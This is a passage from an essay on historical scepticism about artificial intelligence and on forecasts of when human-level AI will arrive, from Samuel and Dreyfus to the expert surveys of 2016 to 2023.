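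Samuel allowed one exception, that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck cited an estimate that duplicating the brain's cells and connections would cost a quintillion dollars, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. That total seems to be a mistake, because the article gives the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost about $10.5 billion at those prices. Today's AI systems are networks that learn by adjusting connections, so although they are not copies of the brain, they are closer to Samuel's exception than to the machines his rule described.

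Samuel (1981) returned to the dispute in comments on a 1952 paper by Wiener. Wiener had been relaxed about automation in that paper because he thought computers would always be far less complex than brains and so would have no independent will. Samuel noted that computers had become much more complex, "but the conclusion is still valid". He expected them to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. He called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession" and largely unjustified. Over two decades, Samuel had raised his estimate of what computers could do without changing his view of whether people would control them. The record up to 1981 supported him, but it covered machines much weaker than the ones under dispute.

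### Dreyfus and Searle

Dreyfus, the philosopher who later refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, had a better argument than most early critics about why progress would be hard. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation and several later books, he argued that people do not rely on rules to act intelligently. A chess player has a feel for which part of the board matters before working out any moves, and a listener resolves an ambiguous sentence from its context without noticing the ambiguity. These skills are tacit, and many depend on having a body. If so, writing more rules brings researchers no closer to human intelligence.

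Dreyfus also accused researchers of what the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had called the first-step fallacy, which is to treat an early success as progress towards the final goal. Climbing a hill gives no reason to think that more climbing will lead to the sky. AI researchers had repeatedly followed an early success with a grand prediction and then met unexpected difficulties, and Dreyfus correctly expected the optimism of 1965 to fade in the same way.

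The mathematician Seymour Papert replied in 1968 with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accusing Dreyfus of an "Unthinkable Fallacy" and defending Simon against the charge of hiding difficulties. By then a chess program had beaten Dreyfus, who had scorned how badly such programs played. Turing's paper already contained the more fundamental reply. One of the nine objections it considered was that nobody can write down rules for everything a person should do, so people can't be machines. Turing agreed that rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", can't cover everything. But he said this is no reason to think there are no laws of behaviour, by which he meant the laws of nature that govern a person's body whether or not the person knows them. A machine can likewise run on exact laws without containing a rule for each thing it does.

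An essay by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart divides AI into a school built on logic, which descends from rationalist philosophy, and a school built on statistics, a kind of idealised neuroscience. Hubert's main criticisms applied to the logic school, and he was right that its rule-based approach would stall. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks, which come from the statistical school and learn tacit skills from examples. But in 1965 he had also concluded, wrongly, that digital computers might be near their limit and that researchers should look to other kinds of machine. Language models have no bodies, so his argument about embodied skill is the part they test least.

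The first-step fallacy is still a serious objection in 2026. Tadepalli's doubt about the step from automating AI research to beating experts in every field has the same form. Proponents can now reply with measurements, such as the steady growth in the length of software tasks that AI completes, whereas the researchers of 1965 had a few demonstrations. Measured progress over time is better evidence than an impressive first step, though it doesn't show how far away the goal is. In 2012, Dreyfus still saw no reason to think that anyone was making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible.

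The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, is more famous than any of these objections but has less to do with superintelligence. Searle imagined sitting in a locked room with a book of instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the instructions he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer does nothing more than this, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the whole system of man, book and paper might understand Chinese even though Searle, who is only one component, doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese.

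Searle said explicitly that his argument set no limit on what computers could do. In his view, even a machine that behaved exactly like a human being would lack understanding. Such a machine could still design a better one, so an intelligence explosion could happen without any machine understanding anything. Some later critics did predict that a lack of understanding would limit performance, describing language models as "stochastic parrots" that could only recombine their training text. Unlike Searle's argument, that prediction could be tested against what the models did, and it turned out to be wrong.

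### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts the growth of technologies and markets, disputed the growth trend rather than what a machine could do. Nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. Rabbits in a field multiply until they run short of grass, and on a graph their numbers follow an S-curve. Modis argued that Kurzweil had mistaken the steep part of an S-curve for an unending exponential. Kurzweil's answer, the cascade of S-curves, doesn't settle the disagreement, because the cascade as a whole might level off too.

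The standard S-curve is the logistic function,

*x*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* the early growth rate and *t*₀ the time at which growth is fastest. Long before *t*₀ the curve is almost exactly exponential, which is why Modis's objection is hard to dismiss. It is also why the objection is hard to use. Take two curves that begin together and grow at the same early rate, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. When the first has reached 9.1, the second has reached only 9.9. Real data are usually too noisy for anyone to tell from that gap which ceiling lies ahead.

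Modis ran into this problem himself when he forecast that internet use would level off near 72%, and it went on rising. This should have been an easy case, since the share of people using something can't exceed 100%. The only known limits on machine intelligence are physical ones, which may be very far away. The S-curve is therefore a good reason to expect growth to slow at some point, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether that will happen before or after machines overtake people.

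One can also accept the acceleration but deny that it leads to a dramatic break. Eden considers this a powerful objection and credits it to the physicist Eric Chaisson, who measured the complexity of systems, from galaxies to living things to aircraft, by how much energy flows through each gram per second. Chaisson expected superintelligence to emerge as the next step in the long rise of complexity, but saw no reason to think it would matter more than earlier steps. He may be right on the scale of the cosmos, but the next step would still matter greatly to the species it replaced.

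### The sceptics of 2025 and 2026

The most influential recent statement of scepticism is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations learn to use them. This last stage is usually the slowest. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Where mistakes can be dangerous, as in hospitals, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

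The older record shows signs of this pattern. Samuel observed in 1981 that Wiener had been too optimistic about the automatic factory and too pessimistic about information processing, because most people in the early 1950s underestimated how hard it was to connect a computer to the physical world.

An intelligence explosion might need very little adoption, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. An AI company can use its own models in its research as soon as they work, without waiting for hospitals or factories, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled suggests that something like this is happening. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the research will run into other bottlenecks, such as the time experiments take, and that inventions still have to spread through the economy before they transform it. The second answer is stronger, but it only supports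 the claim that the economy will transform slowly, not that superintelligence will be slow to arrive.

The economist Daron Acemoglu quantified a similar doubt in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). To a first approximation, a technology's productivity gain is the share of the economy's tasks it affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu estimated that over ten years companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6% of tasks and would save an average of about 14.4% on them, for a total gain of about 0.66% over the decade.

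The same formula can also give large results. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, it would give 25%, although the approximation is unreliable for changes that large. Acemoglu's result is small because he based his inputs on the AI tools of the early 2020s. He also left out new scientific discoveries, which proponents consider the main benefit. His estimate is a useful check on claims about the near-term effect of existing tools, but it has much less bearing on superintelligence, which by definition could do nearly every task.

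Williams calls scepticism of this sort "responsible AI scepticism" and sets rules for it. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly, does not call it fancy autocomplete, and does not confidently predict that progress from current methods will soon stall. Such a sceptic can still expect self-improvement to be slower than proponents think, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and the effects on society to be more gradual. Williams's first, general reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and proponents predict the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years.

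Evidence should move a sceptic more if the sceptic did not expect it. Someone who gives the proponents' view a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, would need evidence 99 times as likely if that view is right as if it is wrong to reach even odds. A responsible sceptic already expects AI to keep getting better at mathematics, so an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be only three times as likely on the proponents' view, which would raise 1% to about 3%. A sceptic who had insisted that machines would never do original mathematics would have to move much further. But good forecasters have given low probabilities to events that then happened. Williams notes that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025.

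### From "cannot" to "not so fast"

| | Common sceptical answer before the 2020s | Responsible scepticism in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Could a machine match human abilities? | No, because it lacks feeling, tacit skill or originality | Yes, in principle |
| Are there tasks it will never do? | Yes, with a list | Few firm claims |
| Could AI improve AI? | Only if people first show it how | Yes, but bottlenecks and diminishing returns will slow it |
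| Would society change quickly? | Rarely discussed | No, because adoption is slow |

Sceptics gave up the fixed lists mainly because anyone can see that an item is wrong once a machine does it. This has happened so often that careful sceptics now mostly avoid such claims. But Narayanan and Kapoor still predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that luck limits how well anyone can forecast an election, whereas most of the items Turing collected came without a reason.

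The claim of impossibility has lost most of its serious defenders, and slowness is now the main argument against. This shift doesn't mean that the same people changed their position, since Dreyfus did not retreat and Williams never held the older view. The "not so fast" argument is also older than it appears in the table. Burck quotes the researchers John Kelly and Oliver Selfridge, who in the early 1960s compared themselves to pioneers on the edge of a new continent with axes they had tested only on twigs. They could cut down any tree in principle, but "trees several miles in girth will take discouragingly long". They had seen nothing that would prove their tools useless. A responsible sceptic could say the same today about harder problems.

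Sceptics and proponents are closer together now than they were in 1960, when Samuel thought Wiener's view required a belief in magic. Williams concedes that he knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism, so a responsible sceptic has to allow that the proponents might be right. He thinks governments and the public should give this possibility a lot of weight.

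## Predicted dates from 1950 to 2012

Sceptics who expect slow progress often cite the forecasting record, and in particular the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. The joke implies that forecasters pick dates about twenty years ahead, and that they keep doing so decade after decade, so the predicted date recedes by a year every year. Forecasts from a single decade could confirm the first claim, but testing the second requires forecasts from many decades.

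### Simon, Minsky and Good

In 1950, Turing expected machines to pass his test about 30% of the time by 2000. Over the next two decades, though, a few prominent researchers gave much nearer dates. Muehlhauser tracked down many of the original texts and quoted them in context in a 2016 history of AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

| Forecaster | Year | Milestone | Predicted date | Years ahead |
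|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines able to do any human work | By 1980 | 20 |
| Good | 1962 | Machine that designs a better one | 1978 | 16 |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Up to 35 |
| Minsky | 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Perhaps 25 to 30 |
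| Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 | 24 |

In one of the most quoted forecasts, Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". But he also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant anything like HLMI. This reading may be too generous to Simon, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. His remark therefore qualifies his forecast about jobs more than his forecast about what machines could do.

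The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was vaguer about dates. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. He probably didn't make the forecast he is most notorious for, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. *Life* magazine quoted him as saying so in 1970, but Minsky denied it, and the article, by the journalist Brad Darrach, is unreliable. For example, it gives Turing's first name as "Ronald". Minsky later said he had agreed with John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI project, that it would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest similar statement by McCarthy that Muehlhauser could find is from 1977, and it gave a range of five to 500 years.

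Good is the only one of the three who left a series of dates. In 1959 he guessed twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that anyone managed it within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he named 1978 and estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. That was a delay of sixteen years in eight, twice the rate in the joke, though by then he was predicting a slightly different machine.

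### One year for each prediction

People tend to remember quotations selectively, so a fair test needs a larger collection. Two researchers working for the Singularity Institute searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) compares these predictions.

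The predictions came in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, rounded down, and the median date from a collection of expert opinions. If someone gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year. He didn't adjust the dates of predictions about superintelligence or about something slightly short of human level. Some cases needed judgement, such as "during this century", which could be a range or a deadline.

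Reducing a vague forecast to a single year can misrepresent it. The midpoint rule would turn McCarthy's "five to 500 years" into 252 years, which he almost certainly did not mean. The rule would also date a forecast of AI "within about 100 years" fifty years earlier than a forecast of AI "in about 100 years", although the two forecasters may mean much the same thing.

Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for dates 16 to 25 years after they were made, as were 13 (39%) of the 33 classed as non-expert. That band contained 34 of the 95 predictions, more than any other band of the same width. There is some truth in the joke, but almost two-thirds of the predictions were outside the band. Experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years, and seven predictions were for years after 2100.

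The choice of band may make the predictions seem to fit the joke a little better than they do. An early blog post about the data, *AI timeline predictions*, reported that a stereotype of 20 to 30 years did not quite fit but that one of 15 to 25 years would. Adjusting a band after seeing where the data cluster produces a stronger cluster than choosing the band beforehand. The count also pools six decades of predictions, most of them recent. It mainly describes what people were saying in the 1990s and 2000s, so it can't show whether the predicted date had been receding since the 1950s.

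### Predictions and the predictor's lifespan

The same data also allowed a test of the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed this in 2007 as the Maes-Garreau law, named after Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had reportedly collected public predictions of when people could upload their minds to computers, and found that each person's date matched the year they would turn seventy. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept the data Maes collected.

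Armstrong and Sotala found 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Twelve of these (22%) named a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. That is not much more than the nine or ten expected by chance if the dates were spread evenly over the sixty years around each predictor's expected death.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, tested the law in another way. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted AI for that year, a thirty-year-old would say fifty years, a seventy-year-old would say ten, and the correlation between age and predicted years until AI would be −1. In AI Impacts' version of the data, it was −0.017, which gives the law almost no support for human-level AI. The group says the law might work better for mind uploading, which could save a person from death more directly than human-level AI would.

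### The error in the expert column

The best-known finding in Armstrong and Sotala's paper was that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, which suggested that expertise added nothing. AI Impacts found that this result came from a spreadsheet error. The public dataset doesn't record whether a person is an expert, but it has a column for how they arrived at the prediction, with eight possible entries, including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Sixty-two predictions are labeled "expert authority" and 33 aren't, which exactly matches the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Sotala agreed that the label must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert.

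"Expert authority" seems to have meant either that an expert gave a date without explaining it or that a non-expert relied on expert opinion. An AI researcher who supported a date with a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, was classed as a non-expert, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups because they explained their reasoning only sometimes. Given this overlap, it is not very surprising that the two groups made similar predictions.

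These repeated names account for only a little over a tenth of the data, and AI Impacts thought that about ten entries were obviously in the wrong group. So the label tracks expertise somewhat, but too loosely to support the finding. The error invalidates the comparison between experts and other people, but it doesn't show that experts forecast any better. It doesn't affect the overall cluster or the test of the Maes-Garreau law, because neither uses the label.

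*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still reports that expert predictions can't be distinguished from non-expert ones, even though this finding had been corrected years earlier. Muehlhauser's 2016 review of AI timelines listed AI Impacts' page on the error among its sources.

Armstrong reran the analysis with the predictors sorted into AI Impacts' four groups:

| | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
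|---|---|---|
| General-AI (AGI) researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are tiny. There are about 13 AGI researchers and eight or nine "others", so 54% is seven people and 13% is one. Armstrong thought that every group except the "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, but the tendency was twice as common among people trying to build general AI as among other AI researchers. This is nearly the opposite of the original finding, because it matters a good deal who is speaking. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a similar picture for predictions since 2000, with a median date of 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.)

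### Why failed predictions look short

By 2012, fifteen of the predictions had failed. Most of these were made before the AI winter, the slump in funding and enthusiasm that followed the boom of the early 1980s. Armstrong and Sotala plotted the number of years between each failed prediction and its predicted date, and saw an "uncanny similarity" to the pattern in the other predictions. They concluded that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors.

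AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains what is wrong with this. A short forecast fails sooner than a long one, so at any moment the failed forecasts are a biased sample of what people used to say. Suppose that in each of four years, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty, and that no AI has arrived by 2012:

| Year of forecast | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
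|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990: failed | 2000: failed | 2010: failed |
| 1990 | 2000: failed | 2010: failed | 2020: open |
| 2000 | 2010: failed | 2020: open | 2030: open |
| 2010 | 2020: open | 2030: open | 2040: open |
| Failed by 2012 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

In this example, ten-year forecasts make up half of the failed forecasts but only a third of all forecasts, even though people's forecasting habits never change. The failed forecasts therefore look shorter-term than the full set.

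If the two sets look alike, as they did to Armstrong and Sotala, forecasting habits must have changed. For both sets to have the same mixture with the first three rows unchanged, forecasters in 2010 would have to make, for example, six ten-year forecasts, three twenty-year ones and no thirty-year ones. They would be much more optimistic than their predecessors, so the similarity between the sets would be evidence that old and new forecasts differ.

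The bias would hardly matter if forecasts covered periods much shorter than the time between them, but in the real data both are around twenty years. With only fifteen failures, though, a resemblance between two graphs is weak evidence, and directly comparing early predictions with late ones is a better test.

### Early and late predictions compared

For that comparison, AI Impacts cut the dataset from 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, summaries of large surveys, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some that the original search had missed. It also replaced Armstrong's single year for each prediction with the earliest date by which the person was, roughly, claiming that AI was more likely than not to exist. This moved the median date from 2030 to 2037. The new method has its own drawback, since someone who says that AI will obviously exist before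 the year 3000 gets a date of 3000.

AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the year a prediction was made and its distance, meaning the number of years until the predicted date. If forecasters had all kept to the same calendar date, their distances would have shrunk as the years passed, and the correlation would have been strongly negative. A correlation near zero, roughly what AI Impacts found, is what we would expect if they had kept to a similar distance. This is the best support in the data for the joke that AI is always twenty years away, though it isn't evidence for the number twenty. AI Impacts also warns that most of the predictions come from the last decade or two of the period, so the correlation is weak evidence about the long run.

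Predictions from before and after 2000 were also similar. AI Impacts compared the shares of each group that expected AI within any given number of years, and they never differed by more than about 15 percentage points. With so few predictions, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The edited dataset has six statements from before 1980, and all six predicted a shorter wait than the overall median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability that all six would is ½ to the power 6, or about 1.6%. That calculation treats the six as independent, which is doubtful because Minsky cited Simon's agreement and famous optimists are easier to find than obscure pessimists. It still seems likely that the people who made public forecasts in those years were unusually hopeful.

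AI researchers' median predicted date was 1988 for predictions made before 2000 and 2051 for those made since. AI Impacts calls the first figure noisy because it comes from only seven predictions, most of them very early. Taken at face value, the median moved by 63 years, which is longer than the time between the two sets of predictions. The typical predicted wait must therefore have grown, rather than staying at a constant length such as twenty years.

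### Michie's survey

The 1972 survey of computer scientists, most of them working in or near machine intelligence, suggests that the expectation of human-level AI within a generation was less widespread than the six early statements might imply. Michie (1973), who published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the field's progress and that he could only record samples of opinion.

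About 27% of those who answered the poll expected computers with adult human intelligence in twenty years or less, 32% expected them in twenty to fifty years, and 42% thought they would take longer than fifty (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). About half of those who replied thought the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs was negligible, and most of the others thought it was substantial.

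In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), Katja Grace, who later led the large surveys of AI researchers, counted 63 responses to the question about dates and gave the median as fifty years, or 2022. She pointed out that this was further ahead than the median in almost every survey since, most of which gave thirty to forty years. AI Impacts ranked it third longest of eleven. The median is imprecise because respondents seem to have had only about five options, with nothing between twenty and fifty years, so some who chose fifty might have preferred thirty-five. Even so, the group was clearly not predicting twenty years, and those who chose more than fifty had not been proved wrong by 2022.

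Sixty-three anonymous answers are better evidence of what the field thought than six public statements. Some difference between the two is normal, because people with exciting predictions are more likely to announce them. AI Impacts found that surveys between 2005 and the early 2010s tended to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people. The gap around 1970 is larger, which suggests that the optimists who became famous were not typical. The field may also have become less optimistic in the twelve years between Simon's forecast and the survey.

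### Loud optimists and quiet decades

According to Muehlhauser's history, the vast majority of early AI papers gave no indication of when human-level machines might arrive. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, so their views are hard to recover, but some were eminent. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came at all. Muehlhauser thinks he would have taken Shannon's opinion very seriously at the time, because Shannon was probably more highly regarded than Simon or Minsky.

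The optimists also had trouble persuading people in person. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce, who had begun by saying he was no computer expert, replied that he was not at all converted. Minsky then bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. Pierce asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

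Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the next few decades. The collection of forecasts contains only three by individuals from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power until it reached an estimate of the brain's. A second boom in the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, when business was booming, to warn colleagues about inflated expectations.

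For about twenty years, hardly anyone published a date for human-level AI, which weakens the claim that the predicted date has always receded. When forecasts became common again, different people were making them. Of the 65 forecasts in the edited collection, five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together, these make up about 70% of the collection. MIRI, which commissioned the original search, had also created the website that published most of the interviews. A search that started from university machine learning departments might have found quite different forecasts.

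Muehlhauser suggested a weaker version of the joke in his 2016 review. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may tend to say between ten and fifty years. Less than ten seems too soon if nobody can see how to build it, and more than fifty seems overconfident unless there is a specific obstacle. From a chart of all the known forecasts and surveys, he judged that the median predicted date had moved about one year later each year, staying ten to fifty years away. This version fits the record up to 2012 better than the original joke, although it relies on an estimate by eye, and a constant distance isn't necessarily a sign of bad reasoning. It is also much harder to refute, because a forecaster could say fifty years in 1972 and twenty in 2012 without contradicting it.

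## Expert surveys since 2009

Individual forecasts are a poor guide to how opinion changes, because each forecaster chooses which milestone to predict and when to predict it. A survey can ask similar people the same question every few years. Researchers have surveyed AI experts many times since 2009, but the early surveys asked different questions of different groups, and a series that kept both roughly constant began only in 2016.

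### Six surveys from 2009 to 2023

In 2009 Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked 21 people at a conference on AGI about four milestones for AI, including passing the Turing test. They published the answers in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011). Müller and Bostrom ran a larger poll in 2012 and 2013. Later surveys went to people who had recently published in machine learning, whether or not they were interested in AGI.

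| Survey | Respondents | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Passing the Turing test | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Most human professions, at the level of a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 machine-learning authors | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
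| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 machine-learning authors | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 machine-learning authors | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2047 |

Between 2013 and 2016, the predicted date moved about twenty years later. This could have happened without anyone becoming more pessimistic, because the milestone was much harder and AGI enthusiasts no longer made up a large part of the sample. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys going back to 1972. They found that most of the combined forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but most of those since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070. Some of that shift probably comes from the same two causes.

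From 2016 to 2022 the surveys all drew on authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added four more conferences and journals, reached about 18,500 working email addresses, and offered each person $50. The response rate was 15%, down from 17% the year before. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about it. The organisers found no sign of a large bias in who replied.

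### How the dates are calculated

The year 2047 is not the answer of a typical respondent. Grace and colleagues asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030. They fitted a smooth curve to the three points, which gives *F*ᵢ(*t*), the probability that person *i* assigns to HLMI by year *t*. They then averaged the curves of all *n* respondents:

*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

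The published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%, their average would be 50% and the published date would be 2047. Sarma and colleagues call 2047 a median estimate, which is a common simplification.

Papers report slightly different years for the earlier rounds because they combine the answers differently. Zhang and colleagues took the median of each of the two numbers that define a person's curve, because this is less sensitive to extreme answers and there is evidence that it produces more accurate forecasts. Their method gives 2058 for the 2016 answers, while the 2025 journal paper by Grace and colleagues gives 2061. Rounding also causes differences. The combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years, which gives 2059 when added to 2022, but the journal paper has 2060.

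These differences are small. A more awkward problem is that both methods fit curves that eventually reach 100%, so they cannot represent the view that there is a real chance HLMI will never exist. When respondents in 2023 wrote "never" instead of a number, Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years. In 2022 they had entered the latest year that anyone else gave.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

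The HLMI date moved one year between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. During those months, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and prominent researchers signed two open letters about the dangers of AI. The wider sample in 2023 does not explain the shift, because respondents from the two original conferences, 58% of the total, had very similar opinions to the full group. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because Grace and colleagues tested the difference among respondents who answered in one of the survey's two formats and found a *p*-value of 0.0001.

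Between 2016 and 2022, forecasts appear stable only on the HLMI question. The predicted date for full automation of labour (FAOL) moved from 2136 to 2164 over that period, before moving to 2116. The later rounds also gave later dates than the 2016 round for 15 of the 18 tasks that all of them included, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Part of that shift may be an artefact, because the organisers kept every task on the list whether or not they thought AI could already do it, and there is no good answer to how many years remain for a task AI can already do. Even so, someone who had followed FAOL instead of HLMI would have concluded in 2022 that researchers were becoming more pessimistic.

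The 13-year shift for HLMI and the 48-year shift for FAOL are about the same size as a share of the expected wait. The wait fell from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from about 142 to 93 for FAOL, a drop of about 35% in each case. One reading is that respondents in 2023 felt everything would happen about a third sooner, so more years came off the forecasts for milestones that had seemed more distant.

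Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. These dates had less room to move, since respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years. But the small average change suggests that researchers did not reach the 2047 estimate by adding up progress on particular tasks. The news of that year seems to have changed their general impression of how fast the field was moving.

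Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for the first three jobs but earlier dates for AI researchers, an exception that matters for the intelligence explosion.

### What respondents expect after HLMI

The median answers to the surveys' conditional questions hardly changed:

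| If HLMI exists | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically (e.g. tenfold) within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| The long-run outcome is extremely good | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| The long-run outcome is extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

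Respondents also read a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion and rated how likely it was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "even chance" each time. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not overall expect an explosion but took the possibility seriously. The most-cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll had given a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, the same as the machine-learning authors surveyed in 2016, although the two polls worded both milestones differently.

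The expected gap between HLMI and superintelligence stayed about the same, so an earlier forecast for HLMI implies an earlier one for superintelligence. Adding thirty years to each HLMI date gives a better-than-even chance of superintelligence by roughly 2090 from the 2022 answers and by 2077, thirteen years earlier, from the 2023 answers. This calculation is rough because it combines summary figures for groups of people who may not have agreed with one another.

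There are good reasons for these conditional forecasts to be steadier than the dates. ChatGPT was evidence about how soon machines might match people, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after that, and nobody had ever seen a machine at that level. In 2023, an expert could reasonably have revised the arrival date of HLMI a great deal while barely changing their forecast for the thirty years after it.

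However, the estimates look steady partly because they are reported as medians. People tend to give round numbers when estimating probabilities, and if many respondents choose exactly 5%, the median can stay at 5% while opinion on either side of it changes. This happened with estimates of the probability of extremely bad outcomes. The median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. Over that year, despite loud warnings about AI, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

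In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues report a median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes and 20% for extremely good ones, the latter unchanged from 2016. The constant 5% for extremely bad outcomes therefore holds for the three rounds run by Grace and colleagues but not for every survey of this population. Across those three rounds, the median for extremely good outcomes changed more, halving after 2016.

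The share of respondents who thought society should give more priority to AI safety research also rose, from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. It rose even though the median estimate of the chance of disaster stayed at 5%.

### Framing effects

A framing effect occurs when people answer a question differently because of a change in wording that should not matter. The surveys contain two large framing effects, and both affect how seriously to take any particular predicted date.

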